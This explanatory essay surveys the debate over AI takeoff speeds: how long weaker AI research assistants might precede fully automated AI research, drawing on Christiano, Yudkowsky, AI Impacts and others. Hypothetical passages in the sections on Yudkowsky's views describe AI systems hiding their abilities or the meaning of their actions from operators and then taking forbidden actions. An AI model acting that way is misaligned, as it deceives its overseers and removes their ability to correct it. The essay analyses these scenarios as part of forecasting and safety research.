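# Whether weaker AI research assistants will come before automated AI research, and how long before

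## The claim, the objection and the three questions they raise

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of building better AI systems. People who study the future of AI have argued for decades about how it will arrive. Some expect AI to help a little, then a lot, then to do nearly everything, with years between these stages in which outsiders could see the progress. Others think the early, useful stage could be so short or so quiet that nobody outside a laboratory would notice it before AI had far surpassed people.

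Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), gave the best-known version of the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Early systems would speed up AI development slightly and later ones significantly before radical acceleration came, with no sudden jump in pace. He also proposed a test for a slow "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently takes about 25 years to double.

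Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered the essay in September 2021 with a running commentary, which opens the transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He objected that Christiano's "before" implied "5 years before" and not "5 days before", though he did not deny that something mediocre would come first. His own figures ranged from an hour to a month. He added that small changes in a design can produce large changes in output, and gave the example of nuclear reactors, which behave very differently on either side of the point where the chain reaction sustains itself.

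Christiano's position, at least, is less absolute than these summaries make it sound. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### The basic terms

AI research is the work of making AI systems better. It includes engineering, running experiments and choosing what to try next.

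A research assistant is an AI system that does part of this work while people do or direct the rest. In the bakery, it would be a machine that weighs, mixes and kneads on request while the baker decides what goes in. Codex, an early system that turned written requests into program code, already fits the definition. Alexander guessed that it had made AI research a little easier.

The research speed-up is how many times faster AI progress runs than it would without AI help. Suppose a bakery's trial loaf takes ten hours, four of preparation and six of rising and baking. A machine that prepares loaves twice as fast as the baker saves two hours, so the bakery completes trials only 1.25 times as fast. Rising and baking are the bottleneck, an input or task that limits the whole process because other inputs cannot replace it. Similarly, an increase in coding speed overstates the research speed-up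 when experiments take as long as before.

Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to make better AI, which then contributes more. In the same way, a blacksmith can use a good hammer to forge a better one, and so on. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) complain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that writers use the phrase inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost everything since the dawn of humanity. A recent, narrower definition covers only technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Under that definition, a weak assistant could never take part in recursive self-improvement.

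Cunningham and colleagues therefore prefer to study self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in people, computing power or other outside inputs. If the blacksmith needs more apprentices each year just to keep improving the hammer at the same rate, the forge has a feedback loop but no self-sustaining acceleration.

A common measure of what AI systems can do is the time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled person, that a model completes at a given success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

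### From Good's machine to the 2008 debate

The idea of an intelligence explosion came from the British statistician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and notes that many people have since questioned the "unquestionably".

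Good's argument starts with a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything. It doesn't include a stage when machines are merely useful in a computer laboratory, which is the stage Christiano's claim is about. Cunningham and colleagues show that even from Good's starting point, the intelligence explosion may fail to happen if new ideas become harder to find or a bottleneck interrupts the loop.

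In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected them. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly. Hanson expected something like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many inventors, many inventions and no single moment when it happened. Yudkowsky expected the process to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on what one counts as the start.

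Hanson began with tools that improve other tools. When two tools each help to improve the other, both can advance together, and quickly if the cycle is short. Such bursts usually run out, and by his count at most three in history had been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. He then imagined a company, UberTool, that would keep its best tools to itself, use them only to make better tools, and emerge once it could dominate most industries. He asked why anyone would believe its business plan.

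The nearest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer whose team built tools for building better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

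Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Engelbart's case lacked what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. A similar measure for AI is the development cycle, the time between an improvement in AI and its use in building the next system. Engelbart's tools sped up some of his colleagues' work, but the colleagues still had to do the inventing, at human speed. His failure is decent evidence that a loop of self-improving tools can exist for years and achieve little, but it is weaker evidence about tools that do some of the inventing.

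By 2013 Yudkowsky had recast the dispute in terms of feedback strength, meaning how much further improvement each unit of improvement causes. At a strength of one half, a gain of 8 units leads to a further 4, then 2, then 1, and the total, including the first 8, never exceeds 16. At one and a half, the same 8 leads to 12, then 18, then 27. He called a strength below one a "fizzle" and a strength well above one, with quick returns, an explosion. He attributed to Hanson a view between the two, with a strength just above one, in which AI gradually raises the growth of the whole economy and no single system matters much.

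### Order, duration and effect

Christiano's sentence and Yudkowsky's reply run together several matters that different evidence bears on.

One question is whether weaker research assistants will come before AI that can do AI research without people. Christiano says they will. Yudkowsky concedes this, but remarks that statements of this kind are often "true, but not the way the person visualized them". Events since then have made the point easier to concede. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, describes tools that are abruptly changing engineering and research jobs while people still run the laboratories.

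Another question is the length of the interval, meaning the calendar time between a modest research speed-up and a very large one. The answer depends heavily on the end points. Yudkowsky notes that if one counts GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, as a forerunner, then "that clock has already started for all the good it does". Such an early start date makes almost any interval look long, but the result would not measure the time between an assistant that matters to a laboratory's output and one that can replace its staff.

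The last question is about effect, or whether the weaker stage changes anything that people can see. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on its usual track until the world abruptly ends. His reasons have little to do with the technology. He argues that cutting the design of a vaccine from a day to an hour achieves little when the delay lies in getting it approved and used. Alexander describes a different way to get the same result, in which progress is steady but nearly all its visible effect comes at the end. He imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though researchers can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely.

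A person can therefore agree that weaker assistants will come first and still hold almost any view on the other questions. Yudkowsky sketches a company whose AI tentatively helps with a dozen internal experiments. The next version works on improving itself, the excited staff give it ten times the computing power, and some versions later it has learned to hide what it can do. A weaker assistant does come first in this story, but it lasts only one or two rounds of development and the public never hears of it. He offers the story as one possibility among many, to show that the existence of weak forerunners does not imply large early effects. *Lossy self-improvement* also accepts that AI is helping to build AI, but concludes that this does not lead to a fast takeoff.

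A process can be gradual without being slow, because it can pass through every intermediate value in any length of time, however short. A research speed-up that doubled every 26 hours would climb from 1.1 to 100 in a week. Even Hanson, the gradualist of 2008, had predicted that the economy would double every month to every year once machines could do skilled human work. A later Astral Codex Ten post compares gradual progress to Mount Everest, where every point is about as high as the point a millimetre away but skiing down is still dangerous. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within a year after that. Davidson's three years cover work across the whole economy, so they don't directly estimate the interval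 in AI research, but they do show that a continuous model can produce a very short transition.

### What people mean by the threshold

Arguments about the interval also depend on where it ends, which writers define differently. Forethought, a research organisation, uses the name ASARA for AI systems that automate AI research and development. It reports that some analysts regard the arrival of such systems as the critical threshold because they expect a runaway loop to follow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the ability to automate research from the runaway loop. Other writers choose a figure for the research speed-up, such as twofold, and ask when AI progress will reach it.

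| Threshold | Condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback strength above one | An improvement in AI causes further improvements larger than itself (Yudkowsky). In a stricter version, progress keeps speeding up with outside inputs held constant (Cunningham and colleagues). | How long each development cycle takes; whether people still do part of the work |
| Full automation of AI research | AI can make, on its own, improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost (Cunningham and colleagues). | Whether the gains then grow or shrink; whether laboratories really do without people |
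| A stated research speed-up, such as twofold | AI progress runs at twice the pace it would have without AI help. | Whether the speed-up feeds on itself or stays at two |

One of these conditions can be met without the others. A laboratory could automate all its research and still see progress slow because each discovery is harder than the one before. Feedback could exceed one while people still choose the experiments, provided machines do a large enough share of the work and the rest does not hold it up. A single good coding tool could double the speed of research without leading to any further speed-up. Two forecasters who disagree about the date of "automated AI research" may therefore be forecasting different events.

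### Why the dispute matters

A longer interval leaves more time to test safeguards on weaker systems. Over three years, a laboratory that finishes a new system every four months could try safeguards on nine generations and see some of them fail. If the interval lasted only five days, the laboratory would have no weaker generation to test, and its safeguards would have to work the first time, on a kind of system that nobody had yet observed. Alexander concludes that the slower a takeoff one expects, the less one needs to get every technical detail right in advance, and the more one should work on the ability to steer governments and companies.

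The amount of warning depends on visible effects, because governments are unlikely to prepare for something that shows up only in a company's internal records, however many years it goes on. Some measures are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists agreements to share power and the repair of slow-moving institutions among these measures.

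Yudkowsky doubts that people would learn much from a weaker stage even if they saw it. He imagines an early AI that avoids some of the things its operators would object to, and operators who happily conclude that it is a good AI. Alexander ends with a commenter called Raemon, who thinks Christiano's world may be the more frightening of the two, because weaker systems would keep changing the situation while people were still trying to carry out plans made for the old one.

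## The argument that weaker assistants come first, and what it leaves out

Christiano bases his claim about AI research on a general argument about inventions. In 2018 he combined an observation about how people build things with two claims about the people who design and fund them. In 2021 he added a claim about pace, which matters most for how long weaker assistants would precede automated AI research.

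### The premises

A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the finished one, so if many people are trying, somebody will probably get the worse version working first. Christiano inferred from this that a slightly worse AI will come before any incredibly intelligent one. Separately, he claimed that the slightly worse AI would transform the world almost as much, producing nearly as much economic growth and military power.

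Christiano expects early effects because designers want AI to be useful. If the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks makes a system much more useful, they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it, so the ability will first appear in a weak form. Evolution, by contrast, did not select for ability in science or technology, which is how he explains the sudden difference between chimpanzees and humans. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the point with a company that designs brilliant products for years but has no sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because the chief executive had long overlooked an obvious profit, which AI firms are unlikely to do.

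Christiano's remaining premise is that if somebody can raise a sum, X, to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half of X for an AI that could merely transform the world. He argued that its owners would have enjoyed six months of "absurd profits".

This funding argument assumes that the interval between weaker assistants and automated AI research is long enough to make money in, so it can't show that the interval is long. Investors who expected a weaker assistant to be obsolete within a week would have little reason to pay for it.

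Christiano concluded from these premises that AI development would accelerate gradually, with no jump even at the end. He expected that by the time the last people left the process, they would be adding modestly to its output and no longer slowing it down. Yudkowsky replied that this was a poor description of how cars replaced horses.

### Why AI would take over at human pace

The 2018 premises don't specify how fast AI will be when it starts to drive its own improvement. In the transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano starts from the moment when people and AI together make AI progress twice as fast as people would alone. He thought research might then take another six months to double in speed again, and three months for the doubling after that. Yudkowsky asked whether a field would qualify if everything in it had sped up except the journal editors. Christiano answered that he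 meant the output of the whole field, including all its real delays, and that he would have been wrong if a human gatekeeper held it up permanently.

He then argued that AI overtakes people "at the point when it is roughly as fast as the humans". He said it would be strange for AI to take over only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, because an earlier AI that took a year to do so would already have matched people. Similarly, nobody would predict that human culture overtook biological evolution only after culture became infinitely fast.

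A week later Christiano and Yudkowsky took the argument further, joined by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. Christiano proposed asking how long any given AI system would need to improve itself to far beyond human level without human help. He guessed that this time halves each year.

Suppose a system finished today would need four years to reach the top. A system finished next year would need two, one finished the year after would need one, and one finished a year after that would need six months. If each begins as soon as it is finished, they reach the top 4, 3, 3 and 3.5 years from today. The systems that need one or two years get there first, because the six-month system starts too late to beat them.

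On this view, the output of AI doubles about once a year while people drive progress. Once AI drives progress instead, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. If the halving continued forever, all of these later doublings would take only twelve months in total. So even on Christiano's gradual schedule, most of the warning comes before AI drives progress.

He saw the schedule as a simplification. He thought people and AI together would most likely outpace AI alone, because each would be better at different parts of the work.

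Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress, and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a fixed task requires as methods improve, or how good the results are for a fixed budget. He later pointed to data showing that the computing power needed to train an image classifier had halved about every year or slightly longer.

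The discussion produced one precise disagreement. Christiano and Yudkowsky both accepted that an AI able to make the climb in two years would come before one able to make it in two hours, but they disagreed about whether it would clearly come more than two years before. If it came only eighteen months before, the two-hour system would finish first. Getting from two years to two hours takes about thirteen halvings, or thirteen years at Christiano's rate of one halving a year. Yudkowsky's position therefore requires the time needed for the climb to fall much faster than that, at least for a while.

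Cotra suggested that some systems would never reach the higher level, however long they ran, so the time they need is infinite. She thought Yudkowsky expected this time to drop from infinity to a small value, whereas Christiano expected it to drop to a large one and then keep falling.

### Technology, ability and effect

Yudkowsky agreed that weaker assistants would come first, but thought they might do so by as little as a month. He based this on human history. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time in evolutionary terms. He didn't say how to convert evolutionary time into AI research time, so the month only illustrates how short the gap could be and isn't an estimate.

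Yudkowsky also disputed the inference that weaker assistants will have a large effect because they come first. He thought the essay kept appealing to an intuition that "precursors with 95% of the technology should at least have 10% of the impact". His counterexample was a self-driving car that copes with 99% of road situations. He said it would have almost no economic value unless somebody built new cities and kept all other cars out.

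He describes three curves between effort and effect, which relate investment to technology, technology to ability, and ability to what happens in the world. He conceded that if all three are smooth, a primitive version of any world-changing technology should make somebody rich. But if any of them has a steep stretch, that conclusion no longer follows. For example, a design that lacks a single insight may perform far worse than one that has it, or a small gain in ability may change behaviour completely. He imagined an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators and does nothing forbidden because they would catch it. A successor that is certain it can hide everything takes the forbidden actions.

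These objections apply more strongly to early effects on the world than to early help with research. The almost-finished key and the almost-finished car are useless because nobody is there to supply the missing part, but a researcher can correct a faulty line of code and use the rest. Cotra also noted that research on hardware and software is mostly unregulated and doesn't face customers, so an imperfect system can be used there without anyone's permission.

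Alexander makes a similar point about people. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for certain problems, so it must be possible to be good enough for two-thirds of the research but not all of it. He imagines the human labour behind each breakthrough shrinking as AI improves, reaching 0.001 hours before zero, so the final step would make little difference. This is a good reason to expect useful assistants at intermediate levels of ability, provided that the remaining human hours aren't the bottleneck, but it doesn't show how long AI would stay at any level.

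### Continuity without a minimum time

If the research speed-up grows continuously from 1.1 to 10, it passes through every level in between, but only a limit on how fast it can grow sets a minimum time for the increase. If the speed-up can at most double each year, the increase takes at least 3.2 years, compared with 3.2 weeks if it can double each week.

Christiano's claim about pace provides part of such a limit. It sets the level at which AI takes over, which rules out a leap from useless to a thousand times faster than people. It doesn't determine how quickly AI reaches human pace or surpasses it. For those speeds, Christiano relied on his separate guess that the time AI needs for the climb halves every year.

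A small model separates the two. Let *a* be AI's contribution to progress as a multiple of the human contribution, so that the research speed-up is 1 + *a*. Suppose that people working alone would double *a* in a time *D*. Since AI is helping, progress runs 1 + *a* times faster than that, which gives

d*a*/d*t* = (ln 2 / *D*) × *a*(1 + *a*).

Solving the equation shows that AI's share of all progress, *a*/(1 + *a*), doubles every *D*. The share is 9% at a speed-up of 1.1, 50% at a speed-up of 2, and 90% at a speed-up of 10.

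| Time in which people alone would double AI's contribution | Speed-up from 1.1 to 2 | Speed-up from 2 to 10 | Whole interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2.5 years | 10 months | 3.3 years |
| One month | 2.5 months | 26 days | 3.3 months |
| A day and a half | 3.7 days | 1.3 days | 5 days |

In every row, AI overtakes people exactly when it becomes as fast as they are, as Christiano said it would. Yet the intervals range from five days to over three years, so his claim about pace is compatible with Yudkowsky's five days. Their disagreement is about the doubling time.

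The interval would be five days only if people working without AI help could double AI's contribution to research every 36 hours. The image-classification series that Christiano cited is much closer to the top row, although computing power per task is only a rough measure of AI's contribution to research. The model also assumes that each doubling takes as much work as the last, so every interval in the table lengthens if discoveries become harder to find.

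Yudkowsky is right that "mediocre comes before great" doesn't imply any particular number of years between the two. Christiano can estimate the gap only by adding a trend and assuming that it continues. Alexander thinks that this is a fair default. He compares it to crossing a gently sloping plateau for a thousand miles. There may be a huge cliff just out of view, and there may have been a few along the way, but someone who predicts a cliff in the next mile needs more evidence than someone who predicts more plateau.

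### What would break the trend

A new method could replace the trend with a steeper one. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, a post from 2018, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, complained that critics had misunderstood the argument for sudden progress. He expected the decisive gains to come from new systems built in new ways, some of which would improve very steeply just as they began to work, rather than from existing systems moving further along their curves. He compared this to the change in quality of Google's search engine between not working and working a little. Sometimes, he thought, a new system would pass all of human knowledge "in an afternoon". Katja Grace replied that by a discontinuity she had always meant one system doing much better than the system before it. This brings their positions closer, since a new system on a steep enough curve would be a discontinuity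 in her sense.

Christiano answered that large jumps mostly happen in fields where few people work. New ideas start small, and as investment grows, the field becomes an industry in which many modest improvements add up predictably. He thought AI was already well on the way to becoming such an industry. Yudkowsky doubted that the money would go to the right approach. Even if trillions went into AI generally, somebody could spend a billion dollars on the approach that matters before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it. Heavy investment makes an overlooked method less likely but can't rule one out, because investors fund the approaches they know about.

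Unused computing power could shorten the interval without any new idea. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody can enlarge a human brain a hundredfold, whereas a laboratory with a promising system can give it a hundred times as many chips. If AI were adding 5% to the pace of research and its contribution grew in proportion to the chips, research would go from 1.05 times its normal pace to 6 times as fast as the laboratory could connect them. The real gain would probably be smaller because, as Christiano noted, returns always diminish as computing power increases. But he agreed that a steep rise in human investment near the end would shorten the yearly doublings before the takeover, and everything after them would start from a faster pace. He also said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research jumped from a total of $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a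 single year.

A laboratory might also leave its assistants idle. Christiano thought a sudden takeoff "very likely" if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. Suppose that AI could add 10% to the pace of research today, that this potential doubles every year, and that a laboratory waits six years to use it. AI's potential contribution is then 6.4 times the human one, so when the laboratory starts using it, research jumps to 7.4 times its unassisted pace, even though the technology improved smoothly throughout. Yudkowsky found it unsurprising that a powerful prototype might go unused, either because its predecessors weren't useful enough for anyone to build research around them, or because large companies had been slow to adopt them.

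Christiano's case depends on competition to keep laboratories from delaying the use of their systems. A laboratory that leaves a sevenfold speed-up unused should lose to one that uses it, so the delay should be short if several laboratories have similar systems. Competition does not shorten the delay if one laboratory is far ahead of the rest, or if a law stops all of them from using their systems.

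### The test by world output

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is based on economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year. At 2.8% annual growth, world output doubles in 25 years. Doubling in one year requires 100% growth, and even doubling in four years requires 19% a year, which would be by far the fastest growth in history.

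Whether a takeoff counts as slow can depend on small differences in how AI grows. In a comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a writer who is evidently Christiano works through a case in which AI output simply adds to human output and triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% of human output to 300%, because the total then rises from twice human output to four times. Over the previous four years, AI output had grown from about 1% of human output to 100%, which nearly doubles the total. Ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest of that doubling, so the takeoff just counts as slow.

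If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output comes sooner, when AI goes from 50% of human output to 200%. Total output had grown by only about half over the previous four years, or somewhat more with ordinary growth, so this takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output grows smoothly in both cases.

The test doesn't measure the research speed-up either. A laboratory could run its research ten times as fast while world output grew at its usual rate, because products would still have to be manufactured, approved by regulators and sold. Output could also rise without any change in the pace of research. Yudkowsky imagined somebody using a fairly crude language model to persuade voters to open their borders and permit more house-building, which doubles the world economy in four years. This would count as a slow takeoff under the test, even though the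 model had contributed nothing to building better AI.

Yudkowsky and Christiano were closer on a narrower measure, the part of the economy that makes computers. Yudkowsky said that if chip production quadrupled from 2.5% of world output, it would begin to look like part of an AI takeoff, even if total output rose by only 10%. Christiano expected AI hardware, software and the research behind them to make up 10–20% of world output by the time AI took over its own improvement.

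Christiano also described a case in which his claim about pace is true but his test fails. AI directly replaces human researchers once it matches their speed, but earlier systems have had no physical effect on the economy. Runaway progress in software follows, and the economic effects come essentially afterwards. He thought this unlikely but coherent. There would be no warning in world output, even if a laboratory's own records had shown research speeding up for several years.

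His probabilities refer to the test. Alexander reported a figure of about one in three for a fast takeoff. That roughly matches the 30% that the commenter under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* remembers giving when he wrote the original essay, though he had since raised it to between 40% and 50%. According to Alexander, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave the slow outcome a 69% chance after the 2021 debate, down about 4%.

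None of these figures is the probability of a five-day interval. A takeoff can narrowly fail the output test and still include years in which weaker systems are at work. In the example where AI output quadruples every year, AI takes nearly three years to go from 1% to 50% of human output, yet the takeoff counts as fast under the test.

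## What historical precedents and ability curves show

Historical precedents are part of the evidence on whether an AI with most of the right ingredients will do most of the work. Yudkowsky's main precedent is the difference between chimpanzees and humans.

### Chimpanzees and humans

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated a few million years ago, a short time in evolution. In the transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech" but less than 10% of their effect on the environment. He argues that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, yet humans gained many abilities together, including some, such as metallurgy, that no ancestor had needed. He concludes that some small change to a brain like a chimpanzee's must produce much broader abilities than the ones selection was acting on, and that AI designers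 might come across a similar change.

Christiano's reply, that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, also limits how much anyone should learn from the case. Suppose his explanation has a 25% chance of being true if intelligence normally improves smoothly. Then a sudden human takeover was at least 25% likely even with smooth improvement, so observing one can multiply the odds in favor of sudden jumps by at most four. Someone who began with 10% confidence in sudden jumps should end with at most about 31%.

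Yudkowsky answered that theories that explain away the few contradictory cases often deserve a low prior probability. If Christiano's explanation had a prior of only 5%, the same person could end at 69%. But Yudkowsky conceded that the curve should look at least somewhat different when designers aim directly for general ability.

Richard Ngo, the alignment researcher who had asked Yudkowsky to respond to Christiano's essay, thought Christiano's explanation depended on two assumptions. The first is that evolution missed simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. The second is that AI designers won't miss similarly simple and powerful changes. Ngo gave the first a 50% probability and the second 30%, so the chance that both hold is 15% if they are independent. He moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff, because so many other considerations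 matter.

He thought chimpanzees most likely lack culture because evolution missed an opportunity, and he gave this explanation 45%. Language needs both a speaker and a listener, while selection acts mostly on individuals. But he gave 40% to the possibility that culture is of little use until a species can copy skills accurately. Raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% doubles the expected length of the chain of teachers and pupils, from about ten to about twenty. In that case, culture could become valuable quite abruptly even if evolution had selected for it all along.

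Ngo pointed out that the AI field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. He also noted that AI designers now choose a training target and leave an optimiser to work out the details. If they choose a target because it is easy to measure, the system's useful abilities may be a side effect of training, as human intelligence was a side effect of evolution.

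Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, defended Christiano with the example of a physics student who suddenly improves at abstract algebra when he needs it, because he had never tried to learn any before. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a post from the same debate, takes Yudkowsky's side. It argues that evolution moves in small steps, so if ability rose suddenly, there must be designs where a small change greatly increases ability, and a search that always heads for the steepest improvement is more likely to find them. A commenter replied that evolution may have begun selecting for intelligence very late and then made continuous progress that was fast only by evolution's standards.

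The comparison between chimpanzees and humans shows that a small change in design can eventually have enormous effects, but it is much weaker evidence about how soon they follow. People with essentially modern brains hunted and gathered for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, so most of the difference between a chimpanzee's life and an engineer's comes from accumulated culture. An AI might accumulate its own equivalent of culture much faster, but we can't estimate how much faster from the human case.

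### Four inventions

Yudkowsky's other precedents are recent enough to have records. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 Flyer, but he points out that these were not machines that "flew but 80% slower". The step to powered flight was abrupt, but the Flyer's speed was unremarkable. Its top speed was about 30 miles per hour, which, according to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, was roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey by AI Impacts, the research group behind Grace's article, found only one jump of more than ten years' progress in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976.

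The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, did break a trend. Early planes flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing was about 1,600 miles. Planes became faster every year, but their speed made no difference to Atlantic travel until they could fly far enough. John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the best liner. Records of Atlantic crossings didn't reflect the previous sixteen years of steady progress in planes, but someone tracking the range of planes could have seen the change coming.

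Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and the world-class player Lee Sedol the following March. The strongest earlier program, Zen, had needed a four-stone head start to beat a top professional. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* quotes the president of the British Go Association, who called the first victory a "large, sudden jump in strength". Yudkowsky says that AlphaGo contained little new technology, so playing strength improved much more than program design did.

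Christiano would plot playing strength against research spending. Zen was mostly the work of one programmer, while AlphaGo had a large team, and he thought even this change was worth only a few years of ordinary progress. AlphaGo also had much more hardware. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that an event in November 2014 used laptops with two processor cores, whereas AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui. Over a longer period, progress looks slow. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that programs took more than thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman play.

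DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Its nearest precursor, the first AlphaFold, came two years earlier. Yudkowsky says that AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of determining these shapes and the first AlphaFold was not, so the step was abrupt for biologists. He thought neither system had affected the wider world much. Christiano guessed that AlphaFold 2 had little economic value. He would be surprised if research in general produced far more value than it cost, but not if a hand-picked success returned ten times its cost. The first AlphaFold is still a clear example of a weaker system that came years before a stronger one.

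Legal obstacles held back Bitcoin's predecessors. Yudkowsky knew of no earlier cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions. E-gold, an earlier digital currency, was already illegal, so he argued that a version 10% better would have achieved nothing and that only a design regulators couldn't stop would succeed. Bitcoin was a sudden advance over its predecessors, but its market value took about twelve years to reach a trillion dollars.

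### A count of jumps

Four chosen examples can't show how common such jumps are. AI Impacts tried to find out by collecting developments that looked like sudden progress, choosing measures for them and finding historical data. It then compared each new record with the level that earlier progress would have predicted. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by 2 a year, a new machine that reaches 800 has made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump moderate if it was at least 10 years, large if it was at least 100, and robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

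AI Impacts examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and twelve, or 32%, had one that was both large and robust. Ten events, including the pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons, caused all the large, robust jumps. Because the researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, they treat their figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are.

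In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere did a separate count of 50 technologies and found big discontinuities in 12 (24%). He suggested assuming that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 8%. Both counts include a jump at any point in the period studied. A jump exactly where AI begins to match human researchers is more specific, which is partly why Shah thought the figure for AI might be as low as 5%.

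How far a technology jumps ahead of its trend depends heavily on the measure. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable brought more than 2,000 years of progress in the speed of a short message, but a text of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but they weren't clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

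Jumps were most common in product features that were not the product's main purpose, such as a ship's size. These features had 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. AI Impacts counted no large jumps in the six product measures closest to what designers were trying to achieve. That fits Christiano's claim that direct effort makes progress smoother, but six trends is a very small sample, and Grace leaves the question open.

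Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the curve one expected. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But ship sizes in AI Impacts' data had been growing more like a hyperbola, a curve that climbs towards infinity at a fixed date, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Someone who expects AI progress to accelerate in the same way might therefore see no discontinuity in a takeoff that lasted a few months.

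Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new material raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance, from around 30 kelvin to over 90. Progress had averaged 0.41 kelvin a year before that and 5.7 afterwards. Grace considers the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden improvement in research assistants would be a reason to expect further improvements sooner.

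Only two of the trends were about AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. AlexNet, a neural network known for its 2012 advance in image recognition, was a few years ahead of a very short trend. Chess programs had improved so steadily that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Language models are a closer precedent than ships. As they get larger, they improve smoothly at the task they are trained on, predicting the next piece of text. But *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reported dozens of tasks, including arithmetic with several digits, on which models scored no better than chance up to a certain size and far better beyond it. The paper called these abilities emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and that they can't be predicted simply by extrapolating from those models.

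Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method often creates the jump. The usual method counts a sum as correct only if every digit is right. When they scored GPT-3 models by how far each answer was from the correct one, performance improved gradually with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods that give no credit for nearly right answers.

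Their result means that forecasters can often use a finer measure to see progress before the usual score moves. But the jump in practical usefulness remains, because an accountant, for example, needs every digit to be right.

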